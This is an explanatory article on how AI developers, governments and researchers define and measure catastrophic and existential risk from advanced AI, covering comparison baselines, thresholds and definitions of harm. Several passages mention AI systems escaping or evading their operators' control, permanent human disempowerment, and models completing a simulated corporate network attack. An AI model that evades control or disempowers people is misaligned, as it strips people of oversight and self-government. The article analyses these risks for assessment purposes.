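# Standard baselines for assessing catastrophic and existential risk from advanced AI

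## What a risk baseline is and why a shared one is proposed

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for the ability to contribute to very large harms, such as a biological attack, the disabling of a power grid or a loss of human control over the systems themselves. A risk baseline is an agreed reference for interpreting the results. A complete baseline would define what counts as a catastrophe, what state of the world to compare the new system with, how to estimate the probability of harm from test results, and how much risk is too much. No agreed baseline exists yet. Developers, governments and researchers answer these four questions differently, so readers usually cannot compare their assessments or add them together.

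Suppose two developers each finish a model that can guide someone with modest training through several hard steps of producing a pathogen. A rival already sells a model that can do the same. One developer compares how well the person does using its new model with how well they do using the tools of 2023, finds a large improvement and puts strict safeguards in place. The other compares its model with everything on sale today, including the rival's model, finds almost no improvement and releases the model with lighter safeguards. Both developers tested competently, but they reached opposite conclusions because they used different baselines.

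Both reference points in this invented example come from company policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes them. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When Anthropic assessed a model before adding safeguards, it used 2023 as a fixed baseline. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, which nobody could already bring about with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models.

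*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' rules on cyberattacks and finds a similar mismatch. OpenAI's rule is based on capability, and a model reaches the "High" level if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well defended target. Google DeepMind's rule is based on consequences, and applies when a model adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's condition but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold at all. The paper compares the wording of the policies, not the companies' assessments of the same model, so it shows that verdicts can diverge but not how often they do.

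### The basic vocabulary

In safety work, risk combines two quantities: how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines the word in this way, and *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI through risk budgets, turns the definition into an expected value. List every outcome ω that could follow from a system's behaviour over a stated period, give each a probability p(ω) and an amount of harm h(ω), and

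risk = Σ p(ω) × h(ω).

The result is an average over possible futures. A 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.001 per cent chance of a million deaths both give ten expected deaths. Many people would not regard these risks as equally bad, so an assessment that reports only the product omits information that matters to them.

The remaining terms are easiest to understand through an example with made-up numbers. The example involves one new model and one kind of attack, which would kill 1,000 people.

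| Situation | Chance of the attack in a year | Expected deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.0% | 10 |
| Models already on sale | 1.8% | 18 |
| New model added, no safeguards | 2.0% | 20 |
| New model added, with safeguards | 1.85% | 18.5 |

Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources. It is 20 expected deaths a year if the developer releases the model without safeguards and 18.5 if it adds them. Safety engineers call the level before safeguards inherent risk and the level after them residual risk. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between the world with the model and a chosen comparison point. With safeguards, the model adds 8.5 expected deaths a year compared with a world without modern AI, and 0.5 compared with a world where its competitors are already on sale. This 17-fold difference comes entirely from the choice of comparison point.

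Developers increasingly work with marginal risk. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), this is attractive because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can measure their total probability well, but a comparison can be informative even when both totals are uncertain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also favours marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattack, provided assessors state the increase as an amount rather than a percentage, since five per cent more deaths from heart attacks is a far larger harm than five per cent more deaths from sharks.

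In practice, developers usually use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards, instead of using any of these quantities as their limit. These thresholds are an imperfect substitute for a limit on risk because the harm from an ability also depends on who can access the model, what else an attacker needs and how strong the defences are.

A developer sets out its thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have adopted it. Under most frameworks, if a model reaches a capability that could enable extreme harm, the developer must judge whether safeguards reduce the risk enough to deploy the model or train it further.

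### Three uses of the word

Writers on AI risk use "baseline" for three things. Most often they mean a comparison point, the state of the world from which an assessor measures added risk. Williams and colleagues give four examples: human performance on the task, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. Even a comparison point that seems clear may need further definition. For example, Koessler and colleagues ask whether one that includes today's AI systems includes the company's own systems or only those of its competitors.

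The word can also mean a common minimum procedure for any competent assessment. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses it in this sense. It criticises the policies of leading AI companies for falling short of the "baseline expectations for risk assessment in mature fields", even though the worst accident in those fields is far smaller than human extinction. Anterola and colleagues mean something similar by harmonisation, which would give every company the same minimum and the same way of measuring whether a model has reached it, while leaving each company free to set stricter limits.

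In quantitative modelling, a baseline is a starting probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which analysts break a harmful scenario into steps and use historical frequencies, incident reports and specialists' judgement to estimate how likely each step would be without language models. They then estimate how the models change those probabilities. This procedure is hard to apply to loss of control, because a scenario in which an AI system escapes its operators cannot occur without AI.

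Even where records exist, the starting figure depends on what the analyst counts. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in harm worldwide each year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, about a thirtieth as much. The two figures are compatible because the FBI's covers only losses that victims reported to it, while the larger one covers the whole world and includes spending on defence. But it would make little sense to compare a regulatory limit derived from one with a limit derived from the other.

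A single study may need a baseline in all three senses. Anterola and colleagues, for example, compare with a world without AI, use a starting figure of $500 billion, and propose that everyone measure models on the same simulated attack. People who agree on the procedure may disagree completely about the starting figure, so it helps to know which sense is under discussion.

No single standard called a risk baseline exists, but separate proposals cover parts of one. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose common bands of expected harm with responses fixed in advance. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, ask only that developers state whether their comparison point includes modern AI. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) would standardise how evaluators describe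 the attacker they are considering.

### What the field counts as unsolved

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of conventional risk management and lists the questions it leaves unanswered, along with who is best placed to answer them. The stages come from international standards and are planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The paper sorts the questions into three classes: those that lack a scientific or technical consensus, those that arise because AI practice departs from established risk management or strains it, and failures of implementation, where people appear to agree on what to do but have not done it properly. It deliberately offers no solutions, and it warns that a short list of problems under a heading may only mean that nobody understands the area well enough to state them.

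Ziosi and colleagues contrast AI development with mature safety-critical industries, which judge inherent and residual risk against criteria fixed in advance, in a stable setting. AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk, and they measure it from different comparison points, some of which change over time. Ziosi and colleagues worry that total risk could rise across the industry undetected while each company's assessments give a false sense of safety. They ask how the field can keep assessments comparable and sensitive to this accumulation, and they classify the question under failures of implementation.

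That classification looks optimistic. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that would implement a baseline, called the choice of baseline an open question in 2025. A reference fixed at one date is clear and consistent, but it may handicap a careful developer whose rivals do less, and it doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. A reference that moves with the market avoids both problems but permits "risk creep", the slow build-up of small increases in risk. The Forum's six members agreed that harmonised practice would help, but they had adopted varied positions on which baseline to use.

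### The case for sharing one

The clearest benefit of a shared baseline is that it makes risk assessments comparable. Ziosi and colleagues observe that some developers treat a threshold as a point at which to stop a release, while others treat it as one of several levels that call for progressively stronger safeguards, so regulators and customers struggle to compare one company's assessment with another's. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for all manufacturers. Experimental results in AI have a similar problem. The threat-actor paper reports work on biology evaluations at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that small differences in participants' expertise or resources can change measured performance a great deal. A result that does not specify the attacker is therefore hard to interpret or compare. According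 to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically measure models against existing tools and proprietary models.

Assessments need to be comparable partly so that someone can add up their results. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussion tends to focus on individual companies' procedures, although society accepts the combined risk from all of them. In the invented example above, if ten successive models each added 0.5 expected deaths relative to the market at the time of its release, they would together add five, but no single assessment would show that total. An auditor could calculate it only if all ten assessments used the same unit and stated their starting points. Even then, simple addition could mislead, because the risks from two models that offer the same help to the same attackers overlap, and Williams and colleagues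 note that two models with different strengths may do more harm in combination than either could alone.

A shared baseline would also give companies less room to choose a convenient standard. The history of their frameworks gives some grounds for this concern. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did not compare its models with competitors' models. The April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic allowed for such a step in 2023 only in an "extreme emergency" and widened the provision in October 2024. These clauses carry conditions. OpenAI, for example, commits to confirming that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announcing it, and staying more protective than the competitor. The record shows that a company can write the test, revise it, and then judge whether it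 has passed, though this is not evidence of bad faith. Anterola and colleagues argue that this puts pressure on other companies, because a developer with strict, checkable limits competes against developers who can claim similar commitments based on weaker limits.

The last argument for a shared baseline is that outsiders could audit it. Companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance in terms that external parties can verify. Anterola and colleagues give an example of a checkable rule. Testers give a model a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a fixed allowance of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and a number of attempts declared in advance. If the model's rate of completing the whole attack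 is distinguishable from zero, the developer must strengthen its safeguards. None of the models they list from before April 2026 completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. An outside laboratory with the same simulation and access to the models could check those results, but not a company's private judgement that uplift is "meaningful".

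### Objections and replies

Critics of early standardisation fear that it would lock in bad methods, and the rule just described illustrates the danger. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to lie above zero so that one lucky run cannot trigger the rule. With the exact interval they choose, however, the lower end rises above zero as soon as the model succeeds once. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25 per cent. A single success therefore still triggers the rule, and a tester who makes more attempts is more likely to get one. Declaring the number of attempts in advance limits this problem, but a legislature that had copied the rule into law would have to amend the law to improve the statistics.

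The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes a deeper version of the objection, aimed at the concepts themselves. It argues that institutionalising marginal risk justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The discussion there gives an example of three developers who each carry an independent 80 per cent chance of a bad outcome. If that outcome is a catastrophe, its total probability is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. Without one of the developers, it is still 96 per cent. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, although catastrophe is almost certain. A standard that recognised only marginal risk would make 3.2 points each developer's official figure.

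The usual reply is that a standard need not prescribe so much. The threat-actor paper argues that developers can standardise how they analyse attackers without agreeing about the threats, and that doing so brings their disagreements into the open. This answers the objection for disclosure rules, because requiring every developer to name its comparison point, and to report the absolute estimate where it has one, commits nobody to a method that may turn out to be wrong. It is a much weaker answer for numerical limits, because most of what they prescribe is the method. Caputo and colleagues concede that the science is immature and that the variety of company approaches has encouraged useful experiment, but they argue that even imperfect risk management could prevent serious harm and that drafting a standard shows where research is missing. Their memo came out of a meeting of experts, and their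 view is a reasonable judgement, but there is no track record in AI yet to support it.

Another objection is that guesses seem more authoritative when expressed as numbers. Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, above all when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. Anterola and colleagues, for example, calculate that to keep the extra expected harm below $1 billion a year, a developer whose model can complete such attacks would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows. The figure depends on their own provisional values for how many attacks AI adds, how often they succeed and how well restrictions on access work. They take the $1 billion benchmark from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident, not to a year's total. They explain all this and call the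 percentage illustrative, but it might well appear in a standard without the explanation.

Those who favour numbers answer that the alternative also contains guesses but leaves them hidden. A developer that sets a capability threshold has made some judgement about likely harm, and an explicit model lets others find the weak assumptions and replace them. In biology, for example, Anterola and colleagues applied the same equations, concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any threshold, and produced a list of missing evidence instead. They also keep their lowest cyber rule independent of the dollar estimates, so that it would still hold if those estimates proved wrong. Caputo and colleagues would reserve quantitative tiers for risks that analysts can model and use systematic scenarios where the error bars are unacceptably large. This division seems right, though it makes the standard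 depend on someone's decision about which risks to treat each way.

The hardest objection to answer is that general-purpose AI systems lack the stable context that standards in other fields rely on. An aviation regulator can limit failures per flight-hour because a flight-hour is much the same for every airliner. Nuclear power, as the Frontier Model Forum remarks, has one clearly defined use. Aviation standards also deal mainly with accidental failure, whereas much of the concern about AI is that people will misuse it on purpose and adapt to defences. *CENTRY* concludes that a model's risk can change with the data, the computing resources or the way it is deployed. Capability tests have the same weakness. In the simulated network attack, raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, so a developer could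 pass or fail depending on its budget.

One response is to include the context in the measurement. Anterola and colleagues therefore fix the token allowance and multiply expected harm by a factor for how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access through a company's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher when the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to copy and modify. The verdict then applies to a model released in a particular way. They say the evidence for these release factors is the weakest in the calculation. Caputo and colleagues add that government institutes are better placed than companies to describe the attackers and defences a model will meet. These methods work best for misuse, because there are records of attacks without AI from crime and war. Loss of control has no such records to supply a starting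 probability, so developers who wanted a shared baseline would have to begin with a common procedure and definition of the harm.

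## How catastrophic and existential harm are defined

Published definitions of catastrophe range from an incident with about 50 casualties to the death of a tenth of humanity, and they serve different purposes. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) ranks emergencies on a five-point scale so that public services and businesses can plan for them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a definition of "severe harm" to decide which model abilities the company tracks. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define the catastrophic risks that large developers must address.

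The other definitions come from studies that asked people for probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and experienced forecasters estimated the chances of a global catastrophe and of human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings.

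| Definition | Deaths | Money | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, level 5, "catastrophic" (example indicators) | Over 1,000 (or over 2,000 casualties) | Tens of billions of pounds | 5 years, or 2 for malicious acts |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss in one incident | None |
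| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | Over 1 million | Over $100 billion | 5 years, to late 2030 |
| Tournament, catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity within five years | None | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | None | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 |

Under the definitions from OpenAI, the two state laws and the Delphi study, an event is catastrophic if it reaches either the death toll or the sum of money. The British figures are only examples. The government combines scores for several kinds of impact, so an event that reaches one of the figures is not automatically catastrophic. The state laws also limit which causes count. Under SB 53, the harm must result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a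 cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. New York's legislature originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, then amended the act to match California's.

OpenAI uses two thresholds for catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. If "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars in that framework mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, its thresholds are at least 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for losses. This passage of the *Frontier Governance Framework* also mentions only fatalities, whereas the Californian statute it paraphrases counts serious injuries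 too. An attack that killed ten people and badly injured sixty would pass the statute's threshold but not the fatality threshold in OpenAI's paraphrase.

OpenAI has also changed its own definition. In 2023, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* covered the severe harm or death of "many individuals", without giving a number, and expressly included existential risk. The 2025 definition gives a number and does not mention existential risk. The definition may change again, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

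The British figures have been more stable. The indicators in the 2025 register match those in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), and the 2026 edition seems to keep the same scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" impact in the new edition still means up to 200 deaths and 400 casualties. The figures mainly cover harm inside the UK. A thousand deaths among 69 million people is the same proportion as about 120,000 deaths worldwide, so an assessor who used the British figure as a global cut-off would set a much lower threshold than the government intended.

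The top level of the British scale, level 5, also has no upper limit. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) places both a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill and a failure of the water supply at this level. The government moved the water failure up to level 5 in 2026 because further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services. The scale works for emergency planners, who need to know which events would overwhelm normal services. It is less useful for AI risk, where much of the disagreement is about how far the harm might exceed the threshold for level 5.

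### How the cut-off changes the probability

Two assessors can agree completely about a danger and still report very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose they both think that the number of deaths AI causes in a single event over the next five years follows

P(at least x deaths) = 1% × (x / 1,000)^−0.5, for x of 1,000 or more.

The formula is invented, but it follows a pattern common in disasters, in which larger events are rarer but their probability falls slowly as size increases. An assessor who defines catastrophe as 1,000 deaths reports a 1 per cent chance. One who uses a million deaths multiplies 1 per cent by 1,000^−0.5, which is about 0.032, and reports roughly 0.03 per cent. With a threshold of a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people, the figure is about 0.001 per cent. The first two assessors agree on the facts, but their figures differ by a factor of about thirty.

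Converting one report into the other requires the exponent, which describes how quickly probability falls as disasters grow. If the exponent were −1 instead of −0.5, the chance of 1,000 deaths would stay at 1 per cent, but the chance of a million deaths would be 0.001 per cent, about thirty times lower than with −0.5. There are no records of large AI disasters from which to estimate the exponent. Readers can therefore infer little about the probability for one cut-off from a published probability for another, unless the assessor also publishes the curve.

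The choice of cut-off also affects which events receive attention. Under the original formula, about 97 per cent of the events that pass the 1,000-death line kill fewer than a million people. But if deaths are capped at the world's population, these events contribute only about 300 of roughly 57,000 expected deaths, and almost all the expected harm comes from the rare events above a million. A low cut-off is a reasonable trigger for reporting incidents, because it gives investigators cases to learn from. But a developer that used it as its only measure of catastrophic risk could greatly reduce the reported probability by preventing the smaller events, with almost no effect on expected deaths.

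A simple remedy is to report the probability at several cut-offs, such as 50, 1,000, one million and 800 million deaths. Readers could then find the figure for whichever definition they need. Safety engineers in other industries already plot the frequency of accidents against the number of people killed. Estimates for the highest cut-offs would be very uncertain, but a single figure for "catastrophe" depends on the same uncertain judgement, and readers can't see that it does.

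Time horizons create a similar problem. The UK government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. It then puts both on the same chart. A cyberattack with a 4 per cent chance of happening within two years would fall in the register's 1–5 per cent band, but at the same rate its chance over five years would be nearly 10 per cent, which belongs in the next band up. This conversion is doubtful for AI because it assumes a constant rate, while the models and the defences against them keep changing. The definitions in SB 53, the RAISE Act and OpenAI's framework contain no time period, so anyone estimating the probability of the harms they describe must first choose one.

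### Why existential risk is more than a larger death toll

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the largest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, even though the second would kill only about 80 million more people. Survivors of the 99 per cent war could eventually rebuild, and civilisation might then last for a very long time, whereas extinction would end it.

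If extinction is so bad because it removes humanity's future, other events that do the same belong in the same class. Nick Bostrom drew this conclusion in his work on existential risk, and included outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently and drastically loses its potential. Two such outcomes come up often in discussions of AI. In permanent disempowerment, people remain alive but can no longer affect the decisions that determine their future, because AI systems make them. In lock-in, a government or small group uses AI to secure its rule so that nobody can ever remove it. Both could happen without any deaths, so a minimum death toll can't be used to identify them.

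Permanence also means that an existential estimate needs a judgement about recovery:

P(existential outcome) = P(collapse) × P(no recovery, given collapse).

Two assessors may both put the chance of a global collapse at 1 per cent. If one thinks humanity would fail to recover in 1 per cent of such cases and the other thinks 50 per cent, their estimates of existential risk are 0.01 and 0.5 per cent. This fifty-fold difference comes entirely from their views on recovery. Smaller societies have collapsed and recovered, usually with outside help or trade, but after a global collapse there would be no outside society to provide either. A regime with AI surveillance would also differ from past dictatorships, which depended on soldiers and officials who could desert. Assessors should therefore report the chance of collapse and the chance of recovery separately.

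The broad definition is hard to apply because nobody living through a lock-in could confirm that it was permanent, and people disagree about which futures count as a drastic loss. The tournament's organisers avoided both problems by defining harm by the number of survivors, which gives forecasters questions with clear answers. But under their definitions, permanent AI rule over eight billion people would not count as extinction, and would count as a catastrophe only if a tenth of humanity had died. A forecaster can therefore consistently give low estimates on the tournament's questions and a high estimate of existential risk in the broad sense.

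United States law also takes the narrow view of existential risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines it as the potential for human extinction, and global catastrophic risks as events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. Permanent disempowerment would therefore be a global catastrophic risk under the statute but an existential risk under Bostrom's definition. The statute sets no threshold in deaths or dollars for global catastrophic risks, and "set back" suggests a loss from which civilisation might recover, so the category includes both temporary and permanent disasters.

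The Act requires a federal assessment and, according to PolicyRisk's summary, a new one every ten years. Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND wrote the first, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* of 2024, for the Department of Homeland Security. They applied the statutory definitions to AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts, and considered damage to societies and ecosystems as well as deaths. For comparing such different hazards, a verbal definition has an advantage over one based on a death toll because it can include a hazard that mainly damages institutions. However, two analysts can apply the same verbal definition and disagree about whether an event qualifies.

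### Deaths, money and democracy on one scale

A definition that puts a number of deaths and a sum of money at the same level treats them as roughly equal in severity. Dividing the money by the number of people harmed shows how much the definitions differ. SB 53 sets $1 billion beside 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $20 million per person. The British scale implies at least £10 million per death, and OpenAI's "severe harm" implies about $100 million per person. On Saeri and colleagues' Delphi scale, the figure is $100,000. US agencies generally value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the Delphi figure is far below the values used in ordinary policy. These definitions were not meant to price lives, but a financial catastrophe on the Delphi scale is a much smaller event than a catastrophe measured in deaths.

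The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic even without a million deaths. If Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $500 billion a year for cybercrime is right, AI would add that much by keeping losses just 4 per cent higher for five years. Saeri and colleagues caution that participants may have concentrated on one type of harm, for instance because financial loss was easy to quantify.

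Their scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and experts applied it to ten areas of harm, including democratic norms and privacy. For democracy, the catastrophic level is "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues warn that their anchors, the examples that fix each level, may not be equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths instead of one million. If so, the scale gives the same label to outcomes that differ a hundredfold in severity. The democracy anchor also covers both a temporary collapse and a permanent lock-in, although permanence is what separates an existential outcome from a catastrophe.

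The "severe" level, just below catastrophe, covers a much wider range of deaths than of financial losses. It starts just above the 1–99 casualties of the "substantial" level and extends to a million deaths, a ten-thousandfold range. Its financial range is only hundredfold, from $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic losses start at $100 billion, so an expert who expects a $50 billion loss must choose between two levels that do not fit as the paper describes them.

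Saeri and colleagues reply that they needed a scale to compare harms across many areas and adapted the best one they could find. They treat 10 per cent as a reference point and acknowledge that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across it. A mismatch between the scale's columns for money and deaths affects risks unequally, so it changes their ranking as well as their probabilities. Unemployment, for example, would probably reach the catastrophic level through money, and a biological weapon through deaths.

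The study's scale had no column for harm to AI systems or animals. It still included risks to the welfare of AI systems, and experts were told to rate these by adapting the column for human and civil rights. Several replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about how to do this, not a judgement about the importance of the risk.

In its 2025 register, the UK government scores impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy, essential services and international relations, and combines the scores into one. The 2026 guide describes overall impact as driven by the most severe consequences. The method of combining scores can greatly change the result. Under a simple average, a disaster that scored 5 for deaths and 1 on everything else would receive less than 2 overall. If the highest score were used instead, it would receive 5, the same as a disaster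 that scored 5 on everything.

A shared baseline would be better if it gave each type of harm its own cut-off and probability. A regulator could still decide that a $100 billion loss and a thousand deaths call for the same response, but it would have to make that decision openly. Damage to democracy would remain the hardest harm to define. A workable cut-off might specify how many countries lose the ability to remove their government through elections or courts, and for how long. In its legal framework, OpenAI lists the undermining of democratic processes among the risks of manipulation by AI. It estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but describes its method for assessing manipulation as still at an early stage.

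### Harm that builds up slowly

Most of the cut-offs assume an event with a beginning and an end, so they can leave out large continuous harms, such as resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. The UK government's 2023 register attributes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and almost 1.3 million worldwide to this resistance. The UK figure is more than seven times the register's example death toll for its top level, and the global figure exceeds the Delphi cut-off every year. Yet the register gives drug resistance no impact score, because the government classes it as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous problem rather than an emergency. Organised crime, which costs the UK at least £37 billion a year, has no score for the same reason.

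Harm from AI could accumulate across many incidents or over decades without meeting these definitions. If a model contributed to 100 separate incidents that each killed 40 people, 4,000 people would die, but no single incident would reach the 50-casualty threshold in SB 53. The tournament's catastrophe question allows deaths to accumulate, but only over five years, so a decline over several decades might not count. A gradual transfer of decisions from people to AI systems might never produce an incident, even if it ended in permanent disempowerment.

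OpenAI's framework deliberately excludes slow harms that society can correct. The company tracks an ability most closely only if the resulting harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure could put it right. The exclusion is defensible because a company can respond to slow, correctable harm after release, but it assumes that someone notices in time. A slow but irreversible harm would meet the "irremediable" criterion, but evaluators must also be able to measure the ability behind it. Gradual disempowerment might fail that second condition because it depends on how millions of people choose to use AI as well as on what any model can do.

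The UK government assesses slow harm separately. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers problems such as drug resistance, disinformation and demographic change, and the government includes the evolving impact of AI among its chronic risks. It considers the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for these risks, so it examines how trends might develop and affect one another instead. Because slow problems can make sudden ones worse, officials responsible for each emergency in the register must show how AI and other chronic risks interact with it. This approach covers harm that a list of events would miss, but it gives no number to compare with a cut-off.

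A cumulative cut-off would apply to all the deaths or losses that AI adds over a set period, such as ten years, whether they come from one disaster or many small failures. Some of these harms would be hard to attribute to AI. After an attack, investigators can ask whether the attacker used a model and how much it helped. But a rise in fraud or unemployment has no single incident to investigate, so an assessor can estimate AI's share only by comparing the actual total with what it would have been with less AI or none.

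## Which comparison point added risk is measured from

Marginal risk comes from a subtraction:

marginal risk = R(world with the system) − R(comparison world),

where R is the expected harm over a stated period. Developers and researchers use at least five kinds of comparison world. Suppose volunteers with modest training try to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, and 40 per cent succeed with help from a new model. The developer could set this invented result beside any of the following.

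| Comparison point | Success rate | Difference from the new model's 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with internet search and no modern AI | 10% | +30 points |
| Volunteers with the models of 2023 | 14% | +26 points |
| Volunteers with the developer's previous model | 30% | +10 points |
| Volunteers with a competitor's best model | 38% | +2 points |
| Experts working without AI | 50% | −10 points |

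All five comparisons are accurate, so the developer could describe its model as four times as useful as the internet, barely better than a rival, or no substitute for an expert. Risk depends on more than the success rate, but the choice of comparison point affects any estimate of harm that uses the trial.

### An idea from the debate over open models

The concept spread in AI policy through an argument about open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much extra misuse society faces because of these models, compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other reference point. Some of the same researchers had recommended this approach in an earlier policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of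 a meeting on openness in AI.

Open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is available on the internet. Without a point of comparison, researchers could look at the same facts and reach opposite conclusions about whether the models make an attack more likely.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst describes the threat and the attacker, estimates the risk without open models, and describes society's existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. This did not make the six studies wrong, but none of them could show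 on its own that open models had increased risk.

They also applied the method to two cases and reached opposite verdicts. They judged the added risk low for tools that find software vulnerabilities automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open model tuned to one person's likeness made it easy for non-experts, and many image models could run on a phone. The verdict on software vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders will keep better access than attackers to the best tools. It would be unsafe to apply it to 2026 models, some of which have completed a simulated attack on a whole corporate network.

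Kapoor and colleagues warned that the marginal risk method misses dangers nobody has thought of and cannot weigh benefits against risks, and they set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. Developers now make the same kind of comparison for closed models and for a wider range of dangers. A world without AI has no risk of losing control of AI, so the marginal risk measured from that baseline equals the absolute risk, and it can be smaller only when the comparison is with other AI systems.

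### What each comparison measures and hides

A comparison with a world without modern AI measures all the risk that AI adds. Google DeepMind's rule on cyberattacks uses this baseline, and so does *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It is also common in studies of human uplift, which test how much a model improves people's performance. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these studies typically compare a model's output with what people can find through internet searches. This baseline doesn't separate one developer's contribution to the risk from another's. If nine similar models are already on sale, the tenth developer's figure includes help that attackers could get from the other nine. Keeping AI out of the comparison group is also becoming harder, since search engines now show AI-written answers.

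A fixed year, such as Anthropic's 2023, partly avoids that problem by specifying which technology counts as old. But "a 2023 baseline" could mean the world as it was in 2023, or today's world with only the AI of 2023. If cheaper laboratory equipment had doubled the risk of a biological attack since then, comparing against the first baseline would wrongly attribute that increase to the new model. The second baseline avoids this error, so it is better for measuring AI's effect, but nobody can observe such a world. Assessors have to approximate it, for instance by giving volunteers old models.

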